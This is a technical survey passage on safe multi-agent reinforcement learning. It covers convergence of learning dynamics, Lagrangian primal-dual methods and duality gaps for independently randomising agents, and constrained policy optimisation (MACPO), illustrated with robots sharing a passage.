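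The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the set of all joint policies is a solid region without holes. If the equilibria were exactly the chain recurrent points, the dynamics would have to bring every joint policy close to the loop after enough time and keep it there. No continuous motion can do this, because it would have to tear the region, just as pulling a disc onto its rim would tear the disc. So under any dynamics for this game, some starting points lead the players to cycle, to settle somewhere that isn't an equilibrium, or to move away from an equilibrium.

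Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) considerably narrow the meaning of this result in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. The game is *degenerate*, with a loop of equilibria that exists because of exact numerical coincidences among the payoffs. Almost all games have no such coincidences. The result also uses a very strong notion of convergence, which requires a single measure of progress that falls at every step until the players reach an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria in a connected set such as the loop. If we require only that every starting point lead to some equilibrium, suitable dynamics exist even for the degenerate game. The simplest moves the players straight towards one fixed equilibrium.

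Milionis and colleagues also prove a theorem about approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. It covers a whole range of games around the degenerate one, but it rules out only dynamics whose chain recurrent points are exactly the set of all approximate equilibria. For the non-degenerate games in that range, Milionis and colleagues give dynamics that lead to exact equilibria, which are approximate equilibria too, so the theorem doesn't prevent learners from getting close to an equilibrium in these games.

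The remaining obstacle is computation. To move straight towards an equilibrium, one has to find it first, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists for this. Biggar and colleagues ask whether there are convergent dynamics in which each step can be computed efficiently, even if the number of steps is enormous. They construct a second, more elaborate family of convergent dynamics and show that if the steps in either family could be computed efficiently, a widely held belief about which problems are hard would be false. The same holds for any dynamics with a measure of progress that can itself be computed efficiently. They conjecture that no convergent dynamics have efficiently computable steps, but argue that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the question.

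A learning rule is *uncoupled* if it uses the other players' actions and the player's own preferences, but not the other players' preferences. Robots from different companies have this limitation, since each can watch what the others do but doesn't know what their owners reward. A rule is *simple* if it stays the same over time and depends only on the last round, and an equilibrium is *pure* if each player uses a single action. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) recounts Hart and Mas-Colell's proof from the 2000s that no simple uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

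This is a worst-case result, and Johnston and colleagues show that the worst case is rare. Among games that have a pure equilibrium and in which no player is ever indifferent between its own actions, a simple uncoupled rule succeeds in all but a small fraction. When there are many players relative to the number of actions, that fraction shrinks exponentially as players are added. Their result doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and it weights all possible games equally, although the game played in a real warehouse is not drawn at random. Randomness also widens what uncoupled rules can achieve. Milionis and colleagues note that another of Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupled rules, a stochastic one, converges almost certainly to approximate equilibria.

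### Games and methods with convergence proofs

A safety argument that relies on learners settling therefore has to specify which games and learning rules it covers. Potential games are the best-understood case. When all agents follow the gradients of their own returns, they jointly climb the shared function Φ, and a path that always goes up can't return to its start. The payoffs xy and −xy have no such function, because Φ can't rise with x at the rate y and also with y at the rate −x.

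Larger, simultaneous changes can still produce cycles in a potential game. Suppose the two robots at the passage share a reward of 1 whenever exactly one of them goes. If both are waiting, the best response for each is to go, so both go and collide. The best response for each is then to wait, so both wait, and the cycle repeats with a collision every second round. *Inertia* prevents the robots from cycling forever. In each round, each robot switches to its best action only with some probability and otherwise repeats its last one. Johnston and colleagues cite a proof that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every potential game, and more generally in any game where some sequence of individual best responses leads from each situation to an equilibrium. The robots may still collide before they settle, 0.5 times on average if both start out waiting and each switches with probability 1/2.

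Johnston and colleagues show that potential games are also very rare among games with many players. A team with a shared reward always plays a potential game, but companies with separate interests may not.

In zero-sum games, *optimistic* and *extragradient* methods, which adjust each step for the change they expect next, do converge to equilibria. Milionis and colleagues list several proofs. Both players have to use a suitable method, and the game has to be zero-sum. The second condition excludes most traffic problems, since both robots lose from a collision.

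Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, take a different route and restrict the agents instead of the game. Their method is an *actor-critic* algorithm, which updates a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of future returns (the critic). Each agent prepares for an imagined opponent that acts somewhat worse for it than the real one does. In a single-step game with payoff matrix $R_i$, agent i chooses its policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

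$$\min_{p}\Big[\pi_i^{\top}R_i\,p+\tfrac{1}{\tau_i}D(p,\pi_{-i})\Big]-\epsilon_i\,\nu(\pi_i).$$

Here p is the imagined opponent's policy, and D measures how far it departs from the real opponent's policy $\pi_{-i}$. A larger $\tau_i$ reduces the penalty on departures, so the agent is more risk-averse. The function ν penalises policies close to deterministic, and $\epsilon_i$ sets the weight of this penalty.

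With enough risk aversion and randomisation, the game has exactly one equilibrium of this modified kind, whatever the payoffs. For one standard choice of D and ν, the condition is

$$16\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2\tau_1\tau_2>1 .$$

For example, if both agents have ε = 0.2, the product of their risk-aversion parameters must exceed about 1.56. In games with many states, the proof also requires a discount factor below some threshold and an actor that learns much faster than its critic, the reverse of common practice. If the agents learn from samples with constant step sizes, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks geometrically to a level proportional to the critic's step size. If the step sizes shrink suitably, this expected squared distance tends to zero. Zhang and Mazumdar believe this is the first such guarantee for general games with discounted rewards and policies that depend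 only on the current state.

However, the agents converge to an equilibrium that reflects their caution and randomness, not to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The calculation also uses the other agent's actual policy, so the agents have to train together or disclose their policies. The proof for learning from samples assumes that each agent tries every action in every state with at least some minimum probability, so each robot must sometimes go when they meet at the passage. If the minimum is 0.05 and the robots choose independently, they collide in at least one meeting out of 400 on average. That is compatible with a budget of 0.1 but not with a guarantee for every run, unless something else blocks the dangerous actions.

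Zhang and Mazumdar tested the method in a pursuit task in which two chasers with a shared reward learned to catch a target whose policy was fixed. Over five runs, their method earned an average reward of 36.7 (standard deviation 2.7), compared with 35.5 (4.9) for MAPPO and 30.2 (9.5) for MADDPG, two widely used multi-agent algorithms. Their method was more consistent, but five runs are few, and Zhang and Mazumdar acknowledge that some of their experiments didn't satisfy the condition for a unique equilibrium. They measured reward rather than safety violations.

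### Average policies that hide violations

When policies keep cycling, the risk can be much higher than a theorem about their averages suggests. Suppose the two robots at the passage both go in the same 3 rounds out of 10 and both wait in the other 7. Each robot's average policy is to go with probability 0.3. If the robots followed these average policies independently, they would collide with probability 0.09, which is within the budget of 0.1, but their actual collision rate is 0.3.

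The gap is the covariance between the two policies, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Writing p̄ and q̄ for the averages over K rounds, we have

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_kq_k=\bar p\,\bar q+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)(q_k-\bar q).$$

In this case, 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.21. For robots that alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 in opposite rounds, the covariance is −0.16, which is why their averages look more dangerous than the policies they use. Learners that react to each other are likely to be correlated, so one can't assume that the covariance is small. To compute it, an auditor needs both robots' policies from each round, because a record of one robot's policy isn't enough.

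Theorems about low regret concern the joint record, which keeps these correlations. When every player has low regret, the frequencies of joint actions approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' separate averages also form a Nash equilibrium, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues explain. But this guarantee covers only payoffs, not a safety cost that the payoffs leave out. To reproduce their joint record after training, the robots would need a shared random signal to select the same past round, and they would then collide at the recorded rate of 0.3.

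Even when the joint average is within budget, some periods can be dangerous. In the aisle example, suppose that the left aisle is narrow, that both robots choosing it incurs a cost of 1, and that the budget is 0.3. Over each complete cycle, p and q both average 0.5 and the expected cost pq averages 0.25, which is within the budget. But if the robots start from p = q = 0.2, they pass through p = q = 0.8 in every cycle, where the expected cost is 0.64. The weak measure of total violation never shows a growing excess because it lets cautious periods offset dangerous ones, whereas the strong measure increases by the same amount in every cycle.

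The averages may also fail to converge if conditions vary, for instance between day and night shifts. Fiez and colleagues proved that when the payoffs of a zero-sum game change periodically, the average strategies can miss the equilibrium even if it never moves. For example, suppose the learners with payoffs xy and −xy run in continuous time, and the sign of both payoffs reverses each time they complete a quarter of the circle. They then retrace the same quarter forever, and their average position stays about 0.9 times the radius from the equilibrium.

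Learners that return near their starting point infinitely often also return near every later point on their path. If their expected cost ever exceeds the budget, it will do so again infinitely often, and by nearly as much, so the strong total violation grows without limit. When monitoring finds no violations for a long period, the learners may only be on a safe part of the cycle.

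## Lagrange multipliers in constrained games

The most common way to learn under a cost limit adds another learner, the *Lagrange multiplier*, which is a penalty weight on cost. It rises while the agents exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. For one agent in a fixed environment, a theorem guarantees that the right multiplier turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. When several agents choose their actions independently, this guarantee can fail, and then no multiplier leads them to their best safe policy.

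### The loop for one agent

The method combines return and cost in one score, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Each round has two steps. First, the agent improves its policy as if its reward were r − λc, with no constraint. Then the program compares the policy's expected cost with the budget and moves the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\}.$$

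This method is called *primal-dual* because the policy is the primal variable and the Lagrange multiplier is the dual variable. Zheng and colleagues, who use it to train robot teams, describe it as an idealised template, since practical algorithms work from sampled costs and often change the update schedule.

Let g(λ) be the highest score that any policy can reach with multiplier λ ≥ 0. A safe policy's score is at least its return, because its constraint term is zero or positive. So g(λ) is at least the best safe return for every λ. The lowest value of g(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the *dual value*, and *strong duality* means that it equals the best safe return.

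Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that CMDPs have this property. A single agent can toss a coin before it starts to choose between policy A and policy B, which gives it the average of their returns and the average of their costs. The achievable pairs of cost and return therefore form a convex set, so a straight line can touch the edge of the set at any budget, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier.

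The usual proof also needs *strict feasibility* (often called Slater's condition), which means that some policy must stay below the budget by a margin $u > 0$. This keeps the optimal Lagrange multiplier finite. If that policy's return is $J_0$ and the best safe return is $J^*$, the multiplier is at most $(J^*-J_0)/u$.

Suppose the second robot at the passage keeps q at 0.2 and the first earns 1 whenever it goes. The first robot's score is p − λ(0.2p − 0.1), so g(λ) is the larger of 0.1λ (always wait) and 1 − 0.1λ (always go). The two are equal at λ = 5, where the dual value is 0.5. The best safe policy, p = 0.5, also earns 0.5, so strong duality holds. But at λ = 5 every p scores 0.5, including p = 1, for which 0.2p is twice the limit of 0.1, so the optimal multiplier alone doesn't make the robot safe.

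### The price as a learner

Suppose the multiplier λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1, and in each round the robot adopts the best policy for the current λ. While λ is below 5, the robot always goes. Its expected cost is then 0.2, and λ rises by 0.01 per round, so the robot is over budget for the first 500 rounds. After that it alternates between always going and always waiting. Its expected cost averages 0.1, as required, but the strong total violation grows by an average of 0.05 per round. If the robot takes small gradient steps instead, p and λ circle each other, as x and y do for the two gradient learners with payoffs xy and −xy.

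*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) criticises Lagrangian methods because the designer must either tune the multiplier without much intuition or let it adapt more slowly than the policy, whereas ideally the constraint would hold throughout training.

Even though its policies oscillate, one agent can still get a safe policy by picking a past round at random and using the policy from that round. Here, the agent would go with probability 0.5. Alatur and colleagues do this in one of their solvers, which converts all the policies so far into a single policy with their average return and average cost.

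Last-iterate results remove the need for this conversion. The strong violation bound of Müller and colleagues relies on a damped version of the loop, which adds a small reward for randomness to the policy's score and pulls the multiplier λ slightly towards zero. If the pull has weight τ, the multiplier stops moving when the cost exceeds the budget by τλ. In the example, with τ = 0.001, the robot stops oscillating and settles near p = 0.525, at an expected cost of about 0.105. This leaves a small permanent excess, which the designer can remove by tightening the budget to 0.095 or reducing τ.

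All of this assumes that a *saddle point* exists, meaning a policy and a multiplier that are each optimal against the other. One exists if strong duality holds; otherwise, the loop has no such pair to converge to.

### A game in which no price works

The loop seems just as natural for several agents. Alatur and colleagues show that penalizing every agent in a potential game for the shared cost, using the same Lagrange multiplier, produces another potential game, so designers can reuse any learning method that works for unconstrained potential games. MAPPO-Lagrangian, a method for cooperating teams, also uses a learned multiplier.

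The 2019 strong duality theorem applies to a team that can choose its joint action as one agent would, but it doesn't cover agents that randomise separately. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) invokes the theorem for a method in which each agent updates its own multiplier and action selection uses the average. The theorem covers the joint learner of Diddigi and colleagues. That learner was the only one of their three methods to end within budget on every task, but the comparison is too small to establish that duality was the reason.

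Alatur and colleagues use a game with one state and one step to prove that strong duality can fail. Two agents share a reward, and each chooses action 1 or action 2. The reward is 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 1/2.

Let x and y be the probabilities with which the agents choose action 2. The expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy and the expected cost is xy. For a given cost m = xy, the sum x + y is smallest when x = y = √m, so the best reward at that cost is

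$$3-2\sqrt m+3m .$$

As m increases from 0 to 1/2, this value first falls and then rises, so it is largest at one of the two ends. It is 3 at m = 0 and about 3.09 at m = 1/2, where x = y ≈ 0.707. The best safe independent policies therefore earn about 3.09.

To find the dual value, we need the maximum score for each value of the multiplier. The score is linear in x and y separately, so some pair of pure actions always reaches this maximum.

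| Joint behaviour | Reward | Cost | Score at price λ | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 + λ/2 | 3.5 |
| They choose differently | 2 | 0 | 2 + λ/2 | 2.5 |
| Both choose 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 − λ/2 | 3.5 |
| Each chooses 2 with probability 0.707 | 3.09 | 0.5 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| A shared coin selects both 1 or both 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The highest score is the larger of 3 + λ/2 and 4 − λ/2. It is lowest at λ = 1, so the dual value is 3.5, about 0.41 above the best safe independent reward. At λ = 1, the agents score the same whether both choose action 2, which is unsafe, or both choose action 1, which is safe. The best safe independent policies score 3.09 for every λ, which is always below the highest score, so a learner that maximises the score never selects them.

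The last row of the table shows where the gap comes from. If both agents see the same fair coin and choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails, they earn 3.5 at an expected cost of 1/2. The dual value is correct for agents that can do this. Agents with separate coins can't, because they sometimes choose differently and then earn only 2. The set of costs and rewards they can achieve is therefore not convex, and a shared coin would make it convex.

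If the agents find the highest-scoring pair in every round, the loop eventually alternates between both choosing 2, which has a cost of twice the budget, and both choosing 1, which has zero cost. Averaging each agent's policy separately gives x = y = 0.5. These averaged policies are safe, with a cost of 0.25, but they earn 2.75, which is less than the agents would earn by always choosing 1.

Agents behave differently if each considers changing only its own action. If both are choosing action 2, neither gains by switching alone until the multiplier exceeds 2. With η = 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0, they stay at twice the budget for about 40 rounds. Then both switch to action 1 and stay there, even after the multiplier returns to zero, because an agent that switches back alone lowers the reward from 3 to 2.

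The failure also occurs outside matrix games. Alatur and colleagues placed two agents in a four-by-four grid, with a cost of 1 for colliding on any square other than the start or the target and a budget of 0.1. In one solution of the dual problem, the agents collide every time.

Not every coupled game has a duality gap. Suppose each robot at the passage earns 1 whenever it goes. The best safe total is then 1.1, at p = 1 and q = 0.1, and the dual value is also 1.1, at a multiplier of 1. At that multiplier, "only the first robot goes" ties with "both go". These outcomes differ only in the second robot's action, so that robot can do the necessary mixing by itself, whereas the tied outcomes in the matrix game differ in both agents' actions. Even at the passage, though, both robots always going scores as well at the optimal multiplier as the best safe policies do.

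### Strict feasibility does not close the gap

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, argue that a stronger form of strict feasibility restores strong duality. They require that each agent, whatever the others do, has some policy that brings the joint cost below the budget by a margin u. They also supply a test for this condition, which solves a zero-sum game for each agent. In it, that agent minimises the cost and all the others, acting as one player, maximise it.

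The matrix game satisfies the condition with a margin of 1/2, because either agent can make the cost zero by choosing action 1, whatever the other does. The gap is still 0.41, so the theorem can't hold for agents that choose independently. Its proof expresses return and cost as linear functions of the probabilities of whole histories of play, then applies a minimax theorem that requires the set of achievable probabilities to be convex. Independent policies don't give a convex set, because an equal mixture of "both choose 1" and "both choose 2" isn't the product of two separate policies.

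The same game is also a counterexample to the convergence rate that Feng and colleagues state. In each round, their algorithm computes an approximate equilibrium at the current multiplier and then updates the multiplier. After the last round, it outputs the policies from a randomly chosen round. They state that if the equilibria are exact, the expected excess over the budget shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. But if the equilibrium solver always returns the highest-scoring equilibrium in this game, half of the rounds have a cost of 1 against a budget of 1/2, so the average excess stays near 1/4. The weaker claim that the average cost over all rounds approaches 1/2 does hold in this game.

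### Letting the agents share a signal

If a shared coin would close the gap, one fix is to give the agents that coin. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a joint action and privately recommends to each agent its part, and no agent gains by deviating. The fair coin in the matrix game gives such an equilibrium. An agent told to choose 1 knows that the other agent will also choose 1, so disobeying would lower the reward from 3 to 2.

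In *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) define a version of correlated equilibrium for constrained games and prove that its Lagrangian has no duality gap. They also give a primal-dual algorithm for which both the remaining gap and the constraint violation of the output shrink like 1/√T. A practical drawback is that the agents still need the coordinating signal after training, and rival companies would have to agree on who sends it.

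Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, instead use the alternation that the loop produces. The agents obtain a Nash equilibrium of the unconstrained game that includes the costs weighted by the current multiplier. They play it for a fixed number of steps (an epoch), update the multiplier from the costs they incurred, and repeat. Das and colleagues claim that the whole sequence of policies is a *nonstationary* Nash equilibrium, where policies may depend on time, and that its costs satisfy the constraint with probability 1.

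In the matrix game, such a sequence can alternate between both agents choosing 1 and both choosing 2, which earns 3.5 on average at an average cost of 1/2. The agents need no separate coin, because they all see the price and can use it to choose the same equilibrium. But "with probability 1" applies to a long-run average here, and the cost in every second epoch is twice the budget. In Das and colleagues' example, two hunters must spend a fraction of their time resting and can make up for a day without rest later, but agents can't make up for a collision.

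The method also assumes an oracle that finds Nash equilibria of unconstrained games. Finding these equilibria is itself a hard problem, and Das and colleagues leave the method's running time as an open question. The follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent its own constraint and multiplier, and again claims convergence to a feasible nonstationary equilibrium.

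### Staying inside the budget

Alatur and colleagues drop the joint Lagrangian and search for an equilibrium directly, using a turn-based method called *coordinate ascent*. The agents start from a joint policy that is within budget. In each iteration, every agent solves its own CMDP almost optimally, given the others' current policies, and reports how much it would gain. Only the agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2.

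Every change raises the potential Φ by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can rise by at most nH, so the process stops within 2nH/ε iterations. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, that is at most 240 iterations. The joint policy stays feasible throughout, as long as the CMDP solver never returns a policy even slightly over budget. If it does, the process can get stuck at an unsafe policy that isn't an equilibrium.

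With one constraint, finding a safe starting point is easy in principle. The designer ignores reward, treats the agents as a single agent, and minimises the joint cost. At least one solution is deterministic, so the agents can carry it out separately. With several constraints, the search may be hard.

The end point depends on where the agents start. In the matrix game, agents that both start by choosing 1 keep choosing it, since neither can gain by switching alone, and they earn 3 rather than 3.09. In the grid, the agents started from a cost of zero and reached a policy under which they collide with probability 0.1, which uses the whole budget.

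When the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they also need data. Alatur and colleagues bound the number of samples, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, by

$$\frac{n|S|H^{8}\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^{3}\zeta^{2}}\quad\text{with a simulator,}\qquad \frac{n|S|^{2}H^{10}\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^{5}c^{2}}\quad\text{without one.}$$

Here |S| is the number of states and $|A_i|$ is the number of actions open to agent i. The simulator must return a next state for any state and joint action. The second bound applies when there is no simulator and the agents have to learn by acting, and it comes with a guarantee of safe exploration. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32. Both bounds depend on the sum of the agents' action counts, whereas the bound for a method that learned over joint actions would depend on their product.

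The margin ζ, from the condition of Feng and colleagues, is the unused budget that any agent can guarantee alone, whatever policies the others follow. The number c is a margin no larger than ζ. Both must be positive, which is a demanding requirement. At the passage, either robot can guarantee a cost of zero by waiting. If three robots share one collision budget, two of them can exceed it by colliding while the third waits, so ζ is negative and neither bound applies.

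A *barrier* is another way to stay within the budget. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) analyses gradient ascent on a modified potential, where the multiplier equals a small constant divided by the unused budget instead of being learned separately. In the example of the robots at the passage, a constant of 0.006 gives a multiplier of 0.1 when 0.06 of the budget is unused and 6 when only 0.001 is unused. Once the steps become short enough, the policies form an approximate constrained equilibrium. The theorem requires each constraint to be concave in each player's own strategy when the other players' strategies are fixed. The passage example meets this condition because pq is linear in p and in q.

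### Costs that add up across agents

The duality gap also disappears if no agent affects another's states, rewards or costs, and the budget applies to the sum of the agents' costs. Each agent can then mix its own policies without shared randomness, because the agents' average rewards and costs add up.

In the zero-sum games of Ding and colleagues, the players have separate states and additive costs, but their rewards conflict, so an ordinary Lagrangian doesn't fit. If we subtract λ times the cost from the first player's payoff, the second player, whose payoff is the negative of the first's, gains by raising the cost. Ding and colleagues use a generalised Lagrangian whose variables are two opposing policies and one multiplier. Both policies take mirror-descent steps, a form of gradient step suited to probabilities, and the multiplier follows its usual update. Because the players' transitions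 are separate, the bounds on regret and violation grow with the sum of the players' state counts instead of the product.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, assume that rewards are separate too. With N agents, a total budget C, and $J^i$ and $J_c^i$ for agent i's long-run average reward and cost, the Lagrangian splits into one problem per agent:

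$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[J^i(\pi^i)+\lambda\Big(\frac{C}{N}-J_c^i(\pi^i)\Big)\Big].$$

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use *state augmentation*, which gives each policy the current Lagrange multiplier as an additional input. Each agent trains offline for a range of multiplier values, and the multiplier keeps changing after deployment. The best policy at the optimal multiplier may be unsafe, but this continued adjustment keeps the constrained quantity near its limit on average. Each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies. The researchers prove a bound on the constraint violation that shrinks as the network becomes better connected and as the agents average more often.

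Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method on buildings that share an electricity grid. Without the averaging, the trained policies met the capacity limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With it, the same policies met both the limit and the demand, at a cost within 0.2 per cent of a central controller's. The method also scaled to 1,000 agents. It allows temporary overloads, and its stated assumptions exclude multi-robot coordination and traffic congestion, so it does not cover the robots at the passage.

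*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* allows neighbours to affect one another's states. The agents maximise their average return, and each has its own cost constraint and multiplier. An agent's policy may depend on the states and policy settings of nearby agents. Each agent exchanges multipliers only with its immediate neighbours and estimates everyone else's. The analysis assumes a known upper limit on the multipliers. It leaves an error that shrinks as each agent takes rewards from a wider neighbourhood into account.

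The guarantee concerns a *first-order stationary point*, where no small change in policies or Lagrange multipliers gives a first-order improvement. The paper states that this isn't a Nash equilibrium. Such points can exist even when there is a duality gap. In the matrix game, the best safe independent policies are stationary at a multiplier of about 1.59. But at that multiplier, the agents' score rises if both become slightly more likely to choose action 2, or both slightly less likely. Plain gradient steps with the multiplier fixed at that value would therefore generally move the agents away from the best safe policies.

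## Constrained policy optimisation for cooperating teams

A designer who trains a whole team can have the training program check each update against the cost limits before an agent adopts it, instead of relying on a learned penalty to bring costs down. Constrained policy optimisation does this for one agent, but its proof doesn't hold when other agents update in the same round. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, adapted the method to teams by having the agents update one after another. They proved that under their algorithm, MACPO, the team's expected return never falls from one round to the next and every joint policy stays within every agent's cost limit.

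### Raising a shared reward one agent at a time

MACPO's agents share one reward. The *advantage* of a joint action in some state is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the current policies, minus the expected return from following them throughout. It splits into one term per agent:

$$A(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A^h(s,a^1,\dots,a^{h-1},a^h).$$

Term h is the gain from fixing agent h's action when the actions of agents 1 to h − 1 are already fixed and the later agents still follow their current policies. The equation holds for any reward function because each term starts from the expected return where the previous term ended.

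Suppose the robots at the passage share a reward of 1 when exactly one of them goes, and p = q = 0.2. Their expected reward is 0.32. If the first robot goes, this rises to 0.8, so the first term is 0.48. If the second then also goes, the reward drops to 0, so the second term is −0.8 and the total is −0.32. If the second robot had judged its action against the first robot's old policy, it would also have expected a gain of 0.48, and both would have gone.

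In each round, the program collects one batch of data and puts the agents in a random order. Each agent in turn chooses a new policy that maximises its own term, averaged over the states the old joint policy visits and over the earlier agents' new policies, minus a penalty for changing. The penalty is proportional to the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between its old and new policies, taken in the state where they differ most:

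$$D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h)=\max_s\sum_a\pi^h(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi^h(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi^h(a\mid s)}.$$

Each agent's score allows for the error from using old data, since the new policies will lead the team to different states. An agent that keeps its old policy scores zero, so its best score is never negative. The agents' scores add up to a lower bound on the rise in expected return, so the expected return can't fall when each agent chooses its best-scoring policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee a rise, since a team that never changes its policies also satisfies it.

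### Sharing out the unused budget

Each agent i also has its own cost, which depends on the state and on its own action, and its own limit $d_i$. (An agent may have several costs, but one is enough to show the method.) Before changing its policy, the agent computes a *surrogate cost* $L_i$, an estimate of how much the change would raise its expected cost if the team kept visiting the same states. Gu and colleagues then state the bound

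$$J_c^i(\bar\pi)\le J_c^i(\pi)+L_i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu_i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here π and π̄ are the old and new joint policies, and $A_c^i$ is the advantage of agent i's own action, computed for cost instead of reward. The last term adds a penalty for every agent's policy change, so each update uses some of every agent's remaining budget.

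An agent must therefore check all the limits before it moves. For each teammate, it takes the unused budget, subtracts the penalties for all the moves made so far in the round, and, if the teammate has already moved, subtracts that teammate's surrogate cost too. Its own penalty may not exceed the smallest remainder. This is how later agents protect the constraints of earlier ones. Suppose three agents have equal coefficients and each starts with 1 unit of unused budget:

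| Step | Agent 1 has left | Agent 2 has left | Agent 3 has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of round | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent 1 moves: penalty 0.4, surrogate cost 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 moves: penalty 0.3, surrogate cost 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Agent 3 still has 0.3 units of its own, but any move would endanger agent 1's limit, so it has to keep its old policy until the next round. For the same reason, an agent whose expected cost already equals its limit prevents all its teammates from moving. (The pseudocode weights the earlier agents' moves by those agents' own coefficients. The proof uses the coefficient of the agent whose limit is being checked, which is what the bound requires.)

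The theorem also requires the team to start within all its limits and the program to know every advantage exactly in every state. The agents must share a reward, or the argument that the return never falls doesn't apply. They must all follow the protocol and report their moves, which rules out outsiders who do not cooperate.

### What the surrogate cost leaves out

The theorem does not cover the robots at the passage, because a collision cost depends on both robots' actions at the same instant. If they used MACPO's surrogate cost anyway, both robots would move to 0.5 again and repeat the earlier failure, even though they updated in turn. The surrogate assumes that the other robot still follows its old policy, and the penalty is zero in a one-step problem because there are no later states.

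The bound can also fail for costs that do have the required form. Suppose the second robot leaves a pallet in the first robot's path with probability 0.2, and a pallet costs the first robot 1 at the next step whatever the first robot does. With γ = 0.99, the first robot's expected cost is 0.198. Its cost advantage is always zero because its actions don't affect this cost, so its surrogate cost and its coefficient $\nu_i$ are zero too. The bound therefore implies that its expected cost can't rise, whatever the second robot does, but the cost rises to 0.495 if the second robot starts leaving a pallet with probability 0.5.

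The error is in the proof of the bound. Gu and colleagues validly apply a single-agent theorem to the whole team as if it were one agent, but they then use the advantage of agent i's own action where the theorem requires the advantage of the joint action. Shorter steps don't fix this, because halving a small change in the second robot's policy halves the extra cost but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. For small enough steps, the penalty is therefore smaller than the extra cost.

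The bound becomes valid if the surrogate averages the joint action's cost advantage over all the new policies, and if the coefficient uses the largest joint-action advantage. Each agent then has to check how its update affects every agent's cost, given the new policies of the agents that updated before it. The decomposition used for reward also applies to cost. The corrected bound also covers costs that depend on several agents' actions. If the first robot at the passage moves to 0.5, the second stays at 0.2, which is the same safe result that turn-based learning gives.

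Some descriptions and variants of MACPO already account for earlier agents' updates. Zheng and colleagues describe a version for shared costs in which the surrogate does this. They also mention IsCPO, a 2023 method by Okawa and colleagues, in which each agent passes information about its update to the next so that later agents can account for the effect on a team-wide cost.

### Step sizes in the proof and in practice

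The penalty permits only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is

$$\nu_i=\frac{4\times0.99\times1}{0.01^2}=39{,}600 .$$

One unit of unused budget therefore allows a total divergence of 1/39,600, or about 0.000025, for the whole team. If one robot used all of it, its probability of going could rise from 0.2 to only about 0.203. The coefficient in the corrected bound is at least as large.

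In their experiments, Gu and colleagues also set γ to 0.99 but allowed each agent a divergence of 0.0065 on simulated walking robots and 0.001 on robot arms. These values are about 257 and 40 times the total divergence the whole team could have with one unit of unused budget. Costs in these tasks are 0 or 1 per step, so the expected discounted cost can't exceed 100. A divergence of 0.0065 gives a penalty of about 257, so at this step size the bound doesn't exclude any possible cost.

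The practical algorithm also limits the average divergence over visited states, whereas the theorem's version limits the largest, so behaviour in a rarely visited state can change a lot. It drops the penalties from the cost check and gives every agent the same fixed trust region, which no longer shrinks when teammates change their policies. It uses first-order Taylor approximations for reward and cost and a second-order one for the divergence, and it estimates all the quantities from samples.

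After computing a step, the agent shortens it until the sampled data show an improvement within the limit. If the update is infeasible, the agent instead takes a step aimed only at reducing its cost. These precautions can't detect a violation that the samples miss. Zheng and colleagues note that practical updates to neural-network policies do not guarantee that every run satisfies the constraint.

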